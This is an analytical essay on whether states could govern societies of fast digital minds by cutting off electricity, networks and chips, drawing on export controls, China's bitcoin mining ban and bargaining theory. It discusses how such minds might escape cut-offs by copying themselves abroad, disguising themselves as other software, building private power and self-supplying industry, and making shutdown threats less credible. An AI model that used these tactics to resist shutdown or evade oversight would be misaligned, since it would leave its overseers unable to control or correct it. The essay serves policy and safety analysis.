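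Later counts show a wider spread. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a study that found 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries. Of these countries, 24 could train models and nine could only run them. Some of the increase may come from counting more companies. *The geography of AI compute*, published on the OECD's AI site, describes the same kind of count for nine providers, which receive over 70% of global spending on public cloud services.

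Ownership of AI computing is more concentrated than its location. The consultancy Deloitte, citing Oxford research, says American and Chinese companies manage 90% of all AI computing. It predicted that countries would gain wider access in 2026, with over $100 billion committed to national computing projects, and that the remaining 10% would probably double by 2030. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77% of the capacity in shared commercial data centers as of June 2025, while low-income countries had less than 0.1%.

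Host states may have more leverage over fast minds than over ordinary cloud customers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* explains that training is hard to move because thousands of chips must work in sync, whereas routine data analysis can run almost anywhere and at any hour. An em spread over a thousand chips would probably be hard to move for the same reason. It could run only at sites with dense hardware and very fast internal links, which few countries have.

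### Network links

Telephone and cable companies own most long-distance fiber, and the states where a cable begins and ends have jurisdiction over it. Network engineers can disconnect a site in seconds or block traffic to particular addresses. A state can isolate a site completely if it controls every cable out of it, but if it controls only one cable on a longer route, traffic may take another route.

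Disconnecting a site from the network is the mildest of the fast cut-offs. A government could do it for a day as a warning, without stopping anybody's thoughts. The damage to humans could still be serious if the site ran their payments or hospitals. Even a Compute Desert country has some leverage over a foreign digital society that needs outside customers, because it can block its own residents from using that society's services.

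### Chips and the machines that make them

Fewer states control chip production than land, electricity or data centers, but their control extends furthest abroad. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) reports that most advanced AI chips are designed in the United States and manufactured in Taiwan and South Korea. The most advanced factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands can therefore each interrupt the supply of new advanced chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed graphics chips in every AI project in their sample for which they had chip information.

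Producers lose control of chips when they sell them. Suppose a digital society's chips last five years and are evenly spread in age. If all deliveries stop, the society loses a fifth of its original computing capacity each year. After one calendar year it still has 80%, and members running 1,000 times faster than humans have had a thousand subjective years to look for other suppliers.

Some researchers have therefore proposed chips that would remain under outside control after the sale. One such chip could prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends it a request, and the chip returns a signed reply. Given the speed of light in optical fiber, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. A later reply proves little, since the network might be slow. This method could expose smuggled chips, but it would not show what they were computing.

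A more ambitious idea is a chip that stops working without regular permission, like the licensed chips that Sastry and colleagues discuss. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three ways to build one:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks could each check the licence and switch off part of the chip. At 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but each one sits exposed on the chip's surface.
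- A single guard processor in a sealed case could watch everything that enters and leaves the chip. The case is easier to protect, but the whole system depends on it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
- Engineers could adapt the counters that an H100 already uses to track its own operations. This would be the cheapest option and the weakest, because people can reach those counters through the chip's basic software.

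In the first design, each chip carries an allowance that shrinks as it computes. The size of the allowance determines how quickly a cut-off works. Chips with enough for 30 days of full use would run for another 30 days after a regulator stopped renewing it. Daily renewals would make the cut-off much faster, but a regulator overseeing a million chips would have to issue about twelve renewals every second.

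Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones most needed to verify a treaty are the least developed. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, a total of five and a half to eight years. Over a similar period, chip production may spread to countries that would not cooperate.

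Simpler tools already exist, such as cloud companies' billing records and electricity meters. Software can also identify AI training from a site's activity with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to evade it. Digital minds with centuries of subjective time to study the software would be a much harder test. Ansari argues that even the hardware only needs to show tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, and doesn't have to be impossible to break. But a broken seal helps only if an inspector sees it in time, and a slow state might take a week to send one.

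If chips that can be switched off remotely worked, they could stop computers as quickly as a power cut and as widely as control over chip supply, and they could target individual machines. The main objection is that whoever held the keys could switch off computers in every country that had bought the chips, and the likely holders are the few states that design and make them. A government in Brazil might reasonably object to officials in Washington being able to stop a data center in São Paulo. Ansari lists sovereignty among the main obstacles to governing AI through hardware.

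Requiring the host country's signature as well would protect the host from foreign interference, but a host sheltering a dangerous digital society could then veto the shutdown. Buyers who distrusted the arrangement would look for chips without an off switch, and their money would help new producers make them.

### Full sets, single levers and none

| States | What they control | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
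| United States | Land, power, networks, about half the world's computing, most large foreign operators, chip design | Enough advanced factories, and ASML's machines |
| China | Land, power, networks, large cloud companies, chip designers of its own | The newest foreign chips and chipmaking machines |
| Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands | An essential step in making advanced chips, and the sites on their own territory | Cloud companies with worldwide reach |
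| Other states that host AI data centers | Land, power and networks at those sites | Operators, in many cases, and chip production |
| States that host none | Their own residents' access to outside services | Anything to switch off |

No state has land, electricity, data centers and chips entirely of its own. The United States comes closest, but it relies on factories and machines abroad. China has some of each, but its chips are weaker. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper published by the Portulans Institute, considers these two the only countries that can currently afford full independence in AI. It suggests that others pool some computing capacity so they can back up their rules when a powerful supplier ignores them. Brookings (2026) recommends that countries map what they depend on and spread it among more suppliers and partners. Many may not make this a priority. CSET, a research center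 at Georgetown University, observes that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it.

Control of these resources is also divided within the United States. In 2026 a county board in Virginia paused applications to build, the governor of Texas froze grid connections, and the federal government decided which chips companies could export. A digital society that lost the support of one of these authorities might keep the support of the others.

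A state needs to control much less to have leverage over a digital society than to be independent itself. Singh and Sengupta score a country's AI sovereignty as a weighted sum of its control over data, computing, models and norms. With equal weights, a country with nearly full control of the other three but no computing would score almost 0.75, although its models would have nothing to run on if foreign suppliers withdrew. A digital society would be just as exposed to the loss of any one essential input.

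Suppose a digital society lived in data centers in Brazil, run by an American company with chips made in Taiwan. Brazil could cut its power in seconds, the United States could order the company to suspend particular members, and Taiwan could slow its growth over several years. None of the three could guarantee that the others would leave the society alone. If each had an independent 5% chance of acting against it each year, the chance that at least one did would be about 14%. A perfectly reliable agreement with Brazil would lower that only to about 10%, so Brazil could ask for less in return than if it controlled every input.

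## Whether a digital society could move elsewhere or supply itself

A cut-off works only until the digital society finds somewhere else to run or another source of what it has lost. That could take anywhere from an afternoon to several years, depending on whether the society can send its minds elsewhere, has to ship its machines, or has to build new ones.

| What the society does | Likely time | What slows it down |
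|---|---|---|
| Sends its minds abroad as files | Hours or days | Network capacity; finding free chips at the other end |
| Ships its machines abroad | Weeks or months | Transport, borders, sites with enough power and cooling |
| Builds new capacity | Years | Construction and the supply of chips |

### Moving minds

Nobody knows how large an em's file would be. If it is a petabyte (a million gigabytes), the village of 1,000 minds in the earlier examples would take about 22 hours to send over cables that carry 100 terabits a second, and a city of a million minds would take two and a half years. Copies of the same person would share much of their data, though, and a careful society would store its members' files abroad in advance and then send only the changes.

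A stored mind does nothing until someone loads it onto chips. The village used a million chips to run 1,000 minds at a speed-up of 1,000. If it can rent only 100,000 chips abroad, it can still run all 1,000 minds at a speed-up of 100, provided those chips have enough memory. Slowing a mind down doesn't reduce the memory it needs. The cut-off would then have lowered the minds' speed by nine-tenths. That might be enough for a government that wanted to slow its neighbors down, but not for one trying to end a dangerous project.

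A large society would have more trouble finding room elsewhere. If it left behind a tenth of the world's chips, its members would need a ninth of the rest to run at their old speed. They might be rich enough to outbid the current users, but they would also need a government willing to host them.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In June 2021 the Chinese government banned bitcoin mining, which forced a computing industry to move, hide or close. Bitcoin miners use specialized computers to compete to guess a number. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's shared record and receives new coins. Miners measure the network's computing power in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

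China's share of Bitcoin's computing power was already falling before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*). After the ban, the whole network lost 38% of its computing power in June, then regained 20% over July and August (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance 2022) dates the low point to June 27, at 57 exahashes per second (EH/s). The network had almost returned to its pre-ban level by December 21, at 194 EH/s, and it set a record of 248 EH/s in February 2022.

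The network therefore took about six months to recover, which would be about 485 years for minds at a speed-up of 1,000. Individual Chinese miners may have done much worse than the network as a whole. American computing power rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 in January 2022, but the figures don't show how much of the increase came from machines moved from China and how much from new ones.

China's share fell to zero and then rose again. The later estimates in the table come from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor, so they are not strictly comparable with the Cambridge estimates. Some network totals are a country's computing power divided by its share.

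| Date | China's estimated share | China's computing power | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 0% | 0 EH/s | 121 EH/s |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | 137 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 EH/s | 188 EH/s |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | 1,030 EH/s |
| Start of 2026 | 11.7% | 125 EH/s | 1,066 EH/s |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | 940 EH/s |

The zero is probably false, because the Cambridge researchers infer miners' locations from a partial sample of internet addresses. Miners usually join pools, which combine many machines and share the winnings. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that a few pools report which countries their members' internet addresses are in, and the researchers assume the rest of the network is distributed the same way. Between May and August 2021, the sample covered about a third of the network. A miner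 who connects through a server abroad also appears to be abroad. Ireland and Germany, for instance, show substantial mining, though the researchers know of no meaningful activity in either.

The Cambridge researchers think many Chinese miners probably never stopped, since nobody could plausibly have built or found hidden sites for a fifth of the world's mining between August and September. They think the miners used foreign servers to hide while the ban was new, then switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident, because a distant server delays their answers and costs them money.

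The fall in the network's total is more reliable, because anyone can estimate it from how fast the network solves its puzzles, without knowing where the machines are. Together, the two figures give a rough idea of how much Chinese mining continued. If China still had its April share of 46% when the ban came, and nothing changed elsewhere, a 38% loss would leave Chinese mining running at 8% of the network's earlier total. That is about a sixth of the Chinese machines and 13% of the reduced network. So most miners did switch off, but a state with a large police force and control of the grid did not reach all of them.

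### Enforcement since then

Chinese bitcoin mining grew again after 2022 partly because some electricity had no other buyer. ForkLog's *China’s Share in Bitcoin Mining Surpasses 14%* (2025) cites a Reuters interview with a miner in Xinjiang, in northwestern China, who said much of the region's energy can't be sent elsewhere. Making and selling mining machines had also remained legal in China. Canaan, a Singapore-based manufacturer of the machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and more than half in the second quarter of 2025.

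In December 2025 officials inspected Bitcoin mines in Xinjiang. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, reported industry estimates that up to 100 EH/s had gone offline. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) disputes this. Two pools that mostly serve North America lost about 200 EH/s during the same days, when a cold snap led American miners to cut their power use. Most pools recovered within the week, and only one Chinese pool stayed down, by about 20 EH/s. This matches the fall from 145 to 125 EH/s in the table, though some miners may have switched off for the inspection and restarted afterwards.

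China's ban on cryptocurrency mining remains in force. In February 2026, eight Chinese authorities issued a notice that prohibits new mines and tells officials to keep inspecting and closing existing ones, according to the lawyers Liao, Xia and colleagues (2026). In November, EconoTimes' *China’s State Council Details Oversight of Tokenization, Virtual Currencies* (2026) reported that a government review for lawmakers had again listed efforts to curb mining.

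In the third-quarter *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, Philpot (2026) attributes the continued decline of bitcoin mining in China to enforcement in Xinjiang. But by his own figures, Chinese mining shrank by 8% between the start of 2026 and June, while the whole network shrank by 12% as the price of bitcoin fell. Low prices alone could explain the Chinese decline.

By June 2026 China still had almost three times as much mining power as in January 2022, though newer machines make more guesses for each unit of electricity. The growth seems to reflect officials' limited effort more than limits on what they could have done. According to TheEnergyMag, they tolerated remote mines whose owners kept quiet, and acted after some owners boasted online. A government that feared a digital society would presumably look harder. It would also have less room for error, because a ban meant to save energy and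 limit speculation can miss a few mines with little harm, but a few undetected digital minds might be enough to restart a dangerous project.

### What the mining case leaves out

Mining machines are unusually easy to move because they need electricity and an ordinary internet connection but can run almost independently of one another. Before the ban, Chinese owners moved them every year to follow cheap hydropower. Rauchs found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the rainy season of 2020, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. Fast minds, by contrast, could move only to the few sites with dense, closely linked chips.

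Miners also tolerate interruption, since an owner who switches off for an hour loses only that hour's income. In Philpot's report, Luxor's chief operating officer describes them as customers that "can power down in an instant", which AI data centers can't yet do. A digital mind could also pause safely if someone had saved its file, but any hospital or market that relied on it would stop. However, digital minds could move over a network, whereas miners had to transport their machines by truck.

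The Chinese government also let the industry take its machines abroad. It wanted the industry off its territory and had no reason to confiscate every computer at the border. A state that wanted a digital society to stop everywhere would try to seize the chips and block the cables first. The Chinese case therefore shows how fast an industry can recover from eviction, but it is weaker evidence of how one would recover if the state seized its machines.

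Some countries became less welcoming to miners who had moved there. Kazakhstan's share of the network rose from 8.2% in April 2021 to 18.1% in August, and its mining power peaked that October. Power shortages followed, then a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 that forced miners to suspend work. The government raised taxes on mining and began pursuing unregistered miners. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan was no longer among the ten largest mining countries. A digital society that arrived suddenly would similarly strain a small country's grid, though it could offer far more in return than miners did.

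### American export controls on chips

In October 2022 the United States began a slower kind of cut-off, denying China the most capable AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in China came under the chip restrictions wherever they operated.

Some Chinese buyers bought slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just inside the US limits, until Washington tightened those limits a year later. Others turned to the black market. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions that restricted Nvidia B300 chips, from a recent generation, had turned up in a data center used by China Telecom.

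SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 chips of the company's own design did about 1.7 times as much computing as a leading Nvidia system with 72 chips, but drew nearly four times as much power. China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them and more electricity. A digital society could do the same only if the state that controlled its electricity allowed it.

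A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent one by sending its work to a data center in another country. Of the substitutes for importing chips, this was the closest to moving digital minds abroad. The controls on chip sales left this option open for four years, which would be 4,000 years for a society running 1,000 times as fast as humans.

On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to limit the computing that companies based in China and about twenty other places can get from data centers abroad. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center abroad needs a licence if they know that the center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to such companies. The limit applies to linked sites as a group, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing one cluster among several buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export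 Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on November 19, that certain data centers already serving these customers have 90 days to get a licence, and that suppliers may have to investigate their customers' customers. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences for the first time, with an exception for some American-owned recipients. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), shipments to about 40 countries already needed them.

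The threshold is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. If one H100 can run one mind at human speed, as Shulman guesses, a single mind running 1,000 times faster would need about 1,000 chips, which is over the threshold. A similar rule against a digital society would therefore apply to nearly every fast mind that tried to rent chips abroad, as long as the chips came from a country that enforced the rule. Enforcement would also depend on knowing who was renting the chips, and a mind can disguise itself as ordinary software belonging to someone else.

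The gap that remains in late 2026 is hard to put in one number. The best sign of it is that Chinese companies rent chips through third countries, which they would have little reason to do if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. Tom's Hardware also reports that Nvidia told data center operators in November that 51% of their business must come from companies outside China, a requirement that would be pointless if Chinese demand were small. So the controls have left Chinese firms short of the best chips without stopping them from building AI. Washington has also had to extend the controls, first to the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the original limits, and later to chips for other countries' data centers.

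### How slowly a chip embargo works

Chips that are already in place keep running during an embargo. Suppose that 9% fail each year and nobody replaces them. The fraction left after t years is

0.91^t,

which falls to one half after about 7.3 years. At a speed-up of 1,000 that is some 7,300 subjective years, longer than the time since people invented writing.

The 9% has some basis in measurement. Meta reported in 2024 that during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, faults in the chips interrupted the work 148 times and faults in their memory 72 times. That is about nine faults a year for every hundred chips. But technicians can often reset or repair a faulty chip, so permanent losses are probably lower and the half-life longer. Older chips might fail more often, and an embargo could also cover power supplies, cables and pumps.

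An earlier example assumed that chips last five years. Owners today often replace chips at around that age because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Under an embargo, the society couldn't buy newer chips, so it would keep its old ones as long as they worked.

A digital society could also get more work out of the chips it already has. If 9% of them fail each year, it can make up the loss by improving its software to do 10% more with each remaining chip. Each saving would be harder to find than the last, but programmers with a thousand subjective years to work on the problem might well keep up for a long time, and a chip embargo might never shrink the society.

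An embargo could still leave the society far behind. If it loses 9% of its chips each year while its rivals double their computing, then after three years it will have 75% of its original chips and they will have eight times their original computing. If they started out equal, the society will have less than a tenth of its rivals' computing. An embargo is therefore more useful to a state that wants to stay ahead of a digital society than to one that wants to stop it.

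| | Power cut | Chip embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Computing left after a day | None, once batteries and generators run out | 99.97% |
| After a year | None | 91% |
| After 7.3 years | None | 50% |
| Likely ways round it | Copies abroad, private power | Smuggling, renting, better software |
| Who can impose it | The host state | The few states that control chip production |

The power cut in the table has to last to be effective. Philpot gives the example of Iran, where American and Israeli strikes hit energy infrastructure in February 2026. Iran's Bitcoin mining power fell from roughly 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s and was still at that level in the third quarter. This hardly affected mining worldwide, since Iran had less than 1% of the network. Similarly, a digital society with copies in many countries would lose one site for months but keep running at the others.

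### Making its own power

A digital society could protect itself against a power cut by generating its own electricity. Many data centers already keep enough diesel to run for a day or two, which would give minds running at 1,000 times human speed several subjective years to finish their work and save their files.

Longer independence is harder. The Texas projects that planned to avoid the grid in 2026 mostly relied on gas, and a gas plant needs a pipeline, which the state can close as easily as it can cut a power line. A nuclear reactor usually runs for 18 to 24 months before it needs new fuel, but its licence takes years to get. Solar panels need no fuel deliveries, but supplying the village's 1.3 gigawatts around the clock would take 5.2 gigawatts of panels if they averaged a quarter of their rated output. At two hectares per megawatt, they would cover about 100 square kilometers. The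 village would also need about 21 gigawatt-hours of battery storage to get through 16 dark hours.

No one could hide an installation of that size, and it would still be on a state's territory. But with private power, the state could no longer stop the society quickly by calling the grid company. The state would have to send people past whatever guards or machines protected the site, and they would probably have to damage equipment that humans might want later.

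The Cambridge researchers name off-grid electricity and scattered, small operations as two of the main ways Chinese miners avoided the ban. Minds willing to live slowly could survive the same way while they waited for a better host. At 1.3 kilowatts each, a hundred minds at human speed would need only 130 kilowatts, which a small hydroelectric plant could supply.

### Robot-built industry

A digital society with its own electricity and buildings would still be vulnerable to an embargo if it couldn't replace its chips. To make replacements, it would need an industry that produced all its own parts, including the machines that make the parts. In a 1980 study of self-copying factories on the Moon, NASA researchers called this property "closure" and counted microelectronics among the parts that would be hardest for such a factory to make.

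If a digital society had to import even a small share of what its industry needs, a state's embargo would eventually stop that industry's growth, but stockpiled parts could first allow enough growth to change the balance between them. Suppose robots can build 99% of what their industry needs, measured by value, and must import the remaining 1%, mostly chips. Before an embargo begins, they store imported parts worth 10% of the industry's starting value. Those parts are enough to build ten more industries of the original size. If the industry doubles every month, the parts run out after about three and a half months, and growth stops at eleven times the starting size.

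As of late 2026, no industry comes close to making everything it needs. People still build chip factories, and the factories rely on suppliers in many countries. China has an enormous manufacturing industry but still lacks the machines that print the finest circuits, which suggests that the last few percent of what an industry needs can be very hard to make. A digital society would have better engineers than any country, but they would still have to wait for mirrors to be polished and test wafers to come out of the furnace.

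If robots did close the gap, the state would lose the leverage it gets from chips and would have to rely on control of the land where the factories stood. The change might also be hard to anticipate, because until deliveries are stopped, a robotic industry that makes 99% of its parts looks much like one that makes them all to an outside observer.

### Data centers in orbit

A society in orbit would not have to rent land or buy power from a grid, and in a suitable orbit its solar panels would get almost constant sunlight. Companies have begun to test computing in orbit on a very small scale. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 chip in November 2025, and Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centers.

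The village would be a much larger undertaking than a test satellite. It would need over four square kilometers of panels, if they turned 22% of sunlight into electricity, and about 1.6 square kilometers of radiators at room temperature, because a machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. If each kilogram of satellite supported 100 watts of computing, the satellites would weigh 13,000 tonnes in total, about thirty times as much as the International Space Station. They would also have to fly close together, because minds at a speed-up of 1,000 on opposite sides of the Earth would wait more than two subjective minutes for an answer from each other.

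A society in orbit would still be under some state's jurisdiction. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for what private parties from their country do in space, and must give them "authorization and continuing supervision". SpaceX's application is an example of this supervision. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. An orbital society would therefore exchange a host state for a state of registry, and it could choose a lenient one, as shipowners do when they register ships in countries with light rules.

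The treaty gives the state of registry a legal right, but that right is of little use if the operators ignore the state's orders, because the state could not send police to orbit. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed a satellite in a test, but shooting down thousands would fill the orbit with debris and endanger everyone else's satellites. A government could close the ground stations that link the society to customers on Earth, but the minds would keep thinking and could still talk to each other.

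Refusing further launches would be safer. Satellites in low orbit typically last about five years before they wear out or run short of the fuel that keeps them up, and technicians can't easily replace a failed chip. A launch ban would therefore work like a chip embargo, but faster. A society in orbit would lose all its machines in about five years, while a society on the ground under a chip embargo would lose about a third of its machines in that time.

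## Whether a threat to cut off supply would be believed

Even a digital society with no alternative will change its behavior only if it believes the state would cut it off. Officials who threatened to do so would be putting at risk an economy that they tax and use every day, so the threat's credibility would depend largely on how much they would lose by carrying it out.

### The side that loses less

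Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explains how trade can give one country power over another. Both countries gain from trade, so each can hurt the other by stopping it. The country that would lose more has to make concessions to keep it going. Eichengreen (2026) calls this Hirschman's "influence effect" and says a dominant state could arrange its trade so that disruption hurt its partners more than itself.

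Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, tested the idea on trade between countries from 2001 to 2021. They measured how unequally the two countries in each pair depended on each other's goods, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. By this measure, Taiwan has power over many larger countries because it dominates semiconductors. When this imbalance rose by one standard deviation, contact and negotiation between the two governments rose by 38.4% on average in the following year. The events they counted range from offers to meet to military threats. The finding suggests that governments take such dependence seriously, but it does not show that the stronger side got its way.

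In a later essay, *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman criticized his own early argument. He came to think that the weaker country may work harder to escape its dependence than the stronger one works to preserve it, because the stronger one has many other concerns. Liu and Yang report that when relations soured after a close election abroad, countries mostly responded by buying less from the new adversary, which fits this view. A fast digital society would have far more time than a ministry to think about its electricity supply.

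### Dividing 100 units

The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 turns Hirschman's idea into a formula. Suppose that an agreement between a state and a digital society is worth 100 units a year. Without one, the state would have S and the society D. If the state's share of the 100 units is x, Nash's solution is the x that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible:

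(x − S)(100 − x − D).

Each side then gets its outside option plus half of whatever is left over, so the state's share is

x = 50 + (S − D)/2.

The table applies this to four cases. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| State's share to society's share | Society cannot move (D = 0) | Society can move (D = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| State can manage alone (S = 30) | 65 to 35 | 45 to 55 |
| State depends on the society (S = 5) | 52.5 to 47.5 | 32.5 to 67.5 |

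In the top left case, the society would have nothing without an agreement, yet it still gets 35 units because the state would also lose 35 units if talks broke down. In the bottom right case, the state's hospitals and budget rely on the society, which could relocate and keep 40 units. The state then gets less than a third of the total. With these numbers, the society's ability to move reduces the state's share by 20 units and the state's own dependence reduces it by another 12.5.

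Only the difference between what each side would get if talks failed affects the split, so a measure that would hurt both equally gains the state nothing. A measure that would leave the state 2 units worse off and the society 10 units worse off raises the state's share by 4 units.

### When waiting costs one side more

Nash's formula leaves out time. Ariel Rubinstein added it in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), in which two sides take turns proposing a split until one accepts. An agreement loses value for each side as it waits, at a rate called that side's discount rate. When offers are frequent, each side's share is the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two.

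As an illustration, suppose that the state discounts at 5% a year and the society at 5% per subjective year. At a speed-up of 1,000, the society's rate is 5,000% per calendar year, so its share is

5 / (5 + 5,000) ≈ 0.1%.

A week's delay reduces the value of an agreement by about 0.1% for the state. For the society, the same week is a 19-year wait, which reduces the value by about 60%. The society would accept a very poor offer today to avoid that wait, so the state can offer it 0.1% of the value and keep the other 99.9%.

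Fast thinking therefore looks like a severe handicap in bargaining, but this result depends on several assumptions that digital minds might not fit.

Digital minds may be more patient than humans. They need not discount a subjective year as heavily as a person discounts a calendar year. At a discount rate of 0.1% per subjective year, the society would get about 5%, and at 0.005% it would get half. They could also slow down to human speed, so that a week of talks felt like a week. Slowing down would work only if the rest of the society could wait too, since its fast rivals elsewhere would keep working.

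A mind that the state has switched off and saved doesn't experience the wait, and it can't accept an offer. A total cut-off would therefore remove the only people who could agree to the state's terms, unless the society had left delegates running somewhere else.

Rubinstein's basic model also assumes that nobody gets anything until both sides agree. If the electricity stays on during the talks, the society carries on as usual and may be happy to negotiate for centuries of subjective time. The state's patience gives it an advantage only once it has cut the supply.

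Until then, delay probably helps the society, because each calendar week gives it 19 subjective years to improve its outside option. If preparing to move abroad raises that option by one unit a day, then under Nash's formula a state that started with 65 units would get only 45 after 40 days. That state should hurry, the opposite of what Rubinstein's result suggests.

An outside option also sets a minimum on what an impatient side will accept. A society that could get 40 units by leaving would refuse anything less, however much it disliked waiting. The 0.1% result therefore applies only to minds that are impatient, can't leave, and have already lost their power.

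### What a halt costs

A cut-off also costs the state something, and fast growth makes even a short one expensive. If a digital economy doubles every 30 days and stops for a week, it resumes growing from where it left off, a week behind. At every later date it is

2^(−7/30) ≈ 0.85

of the size it would have been, or about 15% smaller. The table, also an illustration, compares this with an economy that doubles every 15 years, roughly as the world economy does now.

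| Length of halt | Later shortfall if the economy doubles monthly | Later shortfall if it doubles every 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.1% | 0.0005% |
| One day | 2.3% | 0.01% |
| One week | 15% | 0.1% |
| 30 days | 50% | 0.4% |

If the state taxes the digital economy at a steady rate, its revenue from that tax falls short by the same percentage. An official who counted only the lost week's revenue would badly underestimate the cost. But the shortfall lasts only as long as the fast growth does. If growth later stopped at a ceiling, such as the available electricity, the economy would reach it a week late and lose nothing more.

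A finance minister would see the 15% as a loss, but a security minister who feared the society might see it as the purpose of the halt. The society would find a threat from the security minister much easier to believe.

### Making a threat binding

The economist Thomas Schelling studied threats that nobody would want to carry out, most famously in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If the other side ignores such a threat, the side that made it would only lose by carrying it out. The other side can foresee this, so it has reason to ignore the threat.

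In the most favorable of the four cases above, a state that ordered a permanent cut-off would lose 35 units a year, falling from 65 to 30, perhaps to punish a refusal worth 5. The society could reasonably expect the state to back down.

Schelling's solution is for the side making a threat to make backing down impossible or very harmful to itself. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. A legislature could similarly pass a law that required the grid company to disconnect the society after a specified violation, and gave ministers no power to stop it. A state could also stake its reputation. If it dealt with twenty digital societies and backed down once, the other nineteen would notice, so it might be worth carrying out a threat that hurt the state in order to make its later threats believable.

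A slow legislature makes the threat more believable when a law triggers the cut-off automatically. If repealing the law takes a year, a digital society running 1,000 times faster than humans would face a thousand subjective years of disconnection before the state could relent. But an automatic rule would also act on a false alarm, or on evidence forged to provoke a cut-off.

The society could also bind itself, and could usually do so first. Its members could sign contracts under which anyone who conceded would lose a fortune. But such a commitment only works on an opponent who knows about it. Schelling observed that a person who can't receive a threat is protected from it. Officials who couldn't follow the society's private law might press their demand without knowing about the contracts, and the members would then have to either accept the supply cutoff or concede and lose the money.

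The credibility of a threat also depends on whether the state wants to prevent an action or bring one about. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling calls the first deterrence and the second compellence. A state that tells a society not to build a weapon can wait, but a state that tells it to change its laws has to set a deadline and convince it that the pressure will end if it complies. A society that expected further cut-offs whatever it did would have little reason to give way.

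### Small and reversible cuts

Schelling also suggested breaking a large threat into a series of small ones. The state loses little by carrying out the first step, and doing so makes the next one easier to believe. Suppose a state withholds 1% of a digital society's electricity on the first day and doubles the cut every day until it reaches 100% on the eighth. Over the first five days, the society loses less than a third of one day's supply. Instead of deciding on catastrophe all at once, officials decide each morning whether to take one more step, which they can reverse by switching the power back on. The early steps need not stop anybody's mind, because the society can run everyone a little slower.

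Small cuts may not hurt enough to make the society obey. In the 65-to-35 case, the society loses about 0.1 units from a full day without power, ignoring lost growth. If it would lose 5 units a year by obeying a new rule, it would do better to endure up to about 50 such days a year. The state would also lose about 5 units over those 50 days. Small cuts are therefore more useful against individual offenders. The state loses very little by disconnecting one data center for a week, but the owner may be ruined.

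The eight-day schedule also gives the society warning. At a speed-up of 1,000, eight days is almost 22 subjective years, though fewer as its power runs down, and its members would presumably spend some of that time arranging to leave. A state that wants to change the society's behavior should prefer gradual pressure. But to stop a dangerous project before anyone can copy it elsewhere, the state has to cut everything at once and without notice, so it can't use the threat to bargain.

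### Harm to the minds themselves

If digital minds have moral standing, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, a total cut-off would also harm the minds the state is trying to govern. This makes the threat less credible, because voters who thought of the minds as people might not tolerate a cut-off, and a court might forbid it.

A government could more convincingly threaten to cut off supply to a digital society if it regarded the minds there as equipment. Recognizing their rights would therefore reduce the state's leverage, and officials who wanted to keep that leverage would have a motive to deny that the minds could suffer.

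The harm from a cut-off depends on what happens to the minds' files. If the minds restart later from saved copies, they lose whatever they learned after the last save. At a speed-up of 1,000, they could lose up to 42 days of memory with hourly saves, or up to 2.7 years with daily saves. If the state destroyed the files or never allowed a restart, the cut-off would be much closer to mass killing. A state could make its threat more believable by promising to protect the files and let the minds restart, because its own citizens would then find a cut-off easier to accept.

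The society could make the threat less believable by declining to keep backups, or by running emulations of voters' dead relatives at the sites most exposed to a cut-off. Both would be cruel to the minds involved, but they would make turning off the power morally worse.

### Governments that shut down the internet

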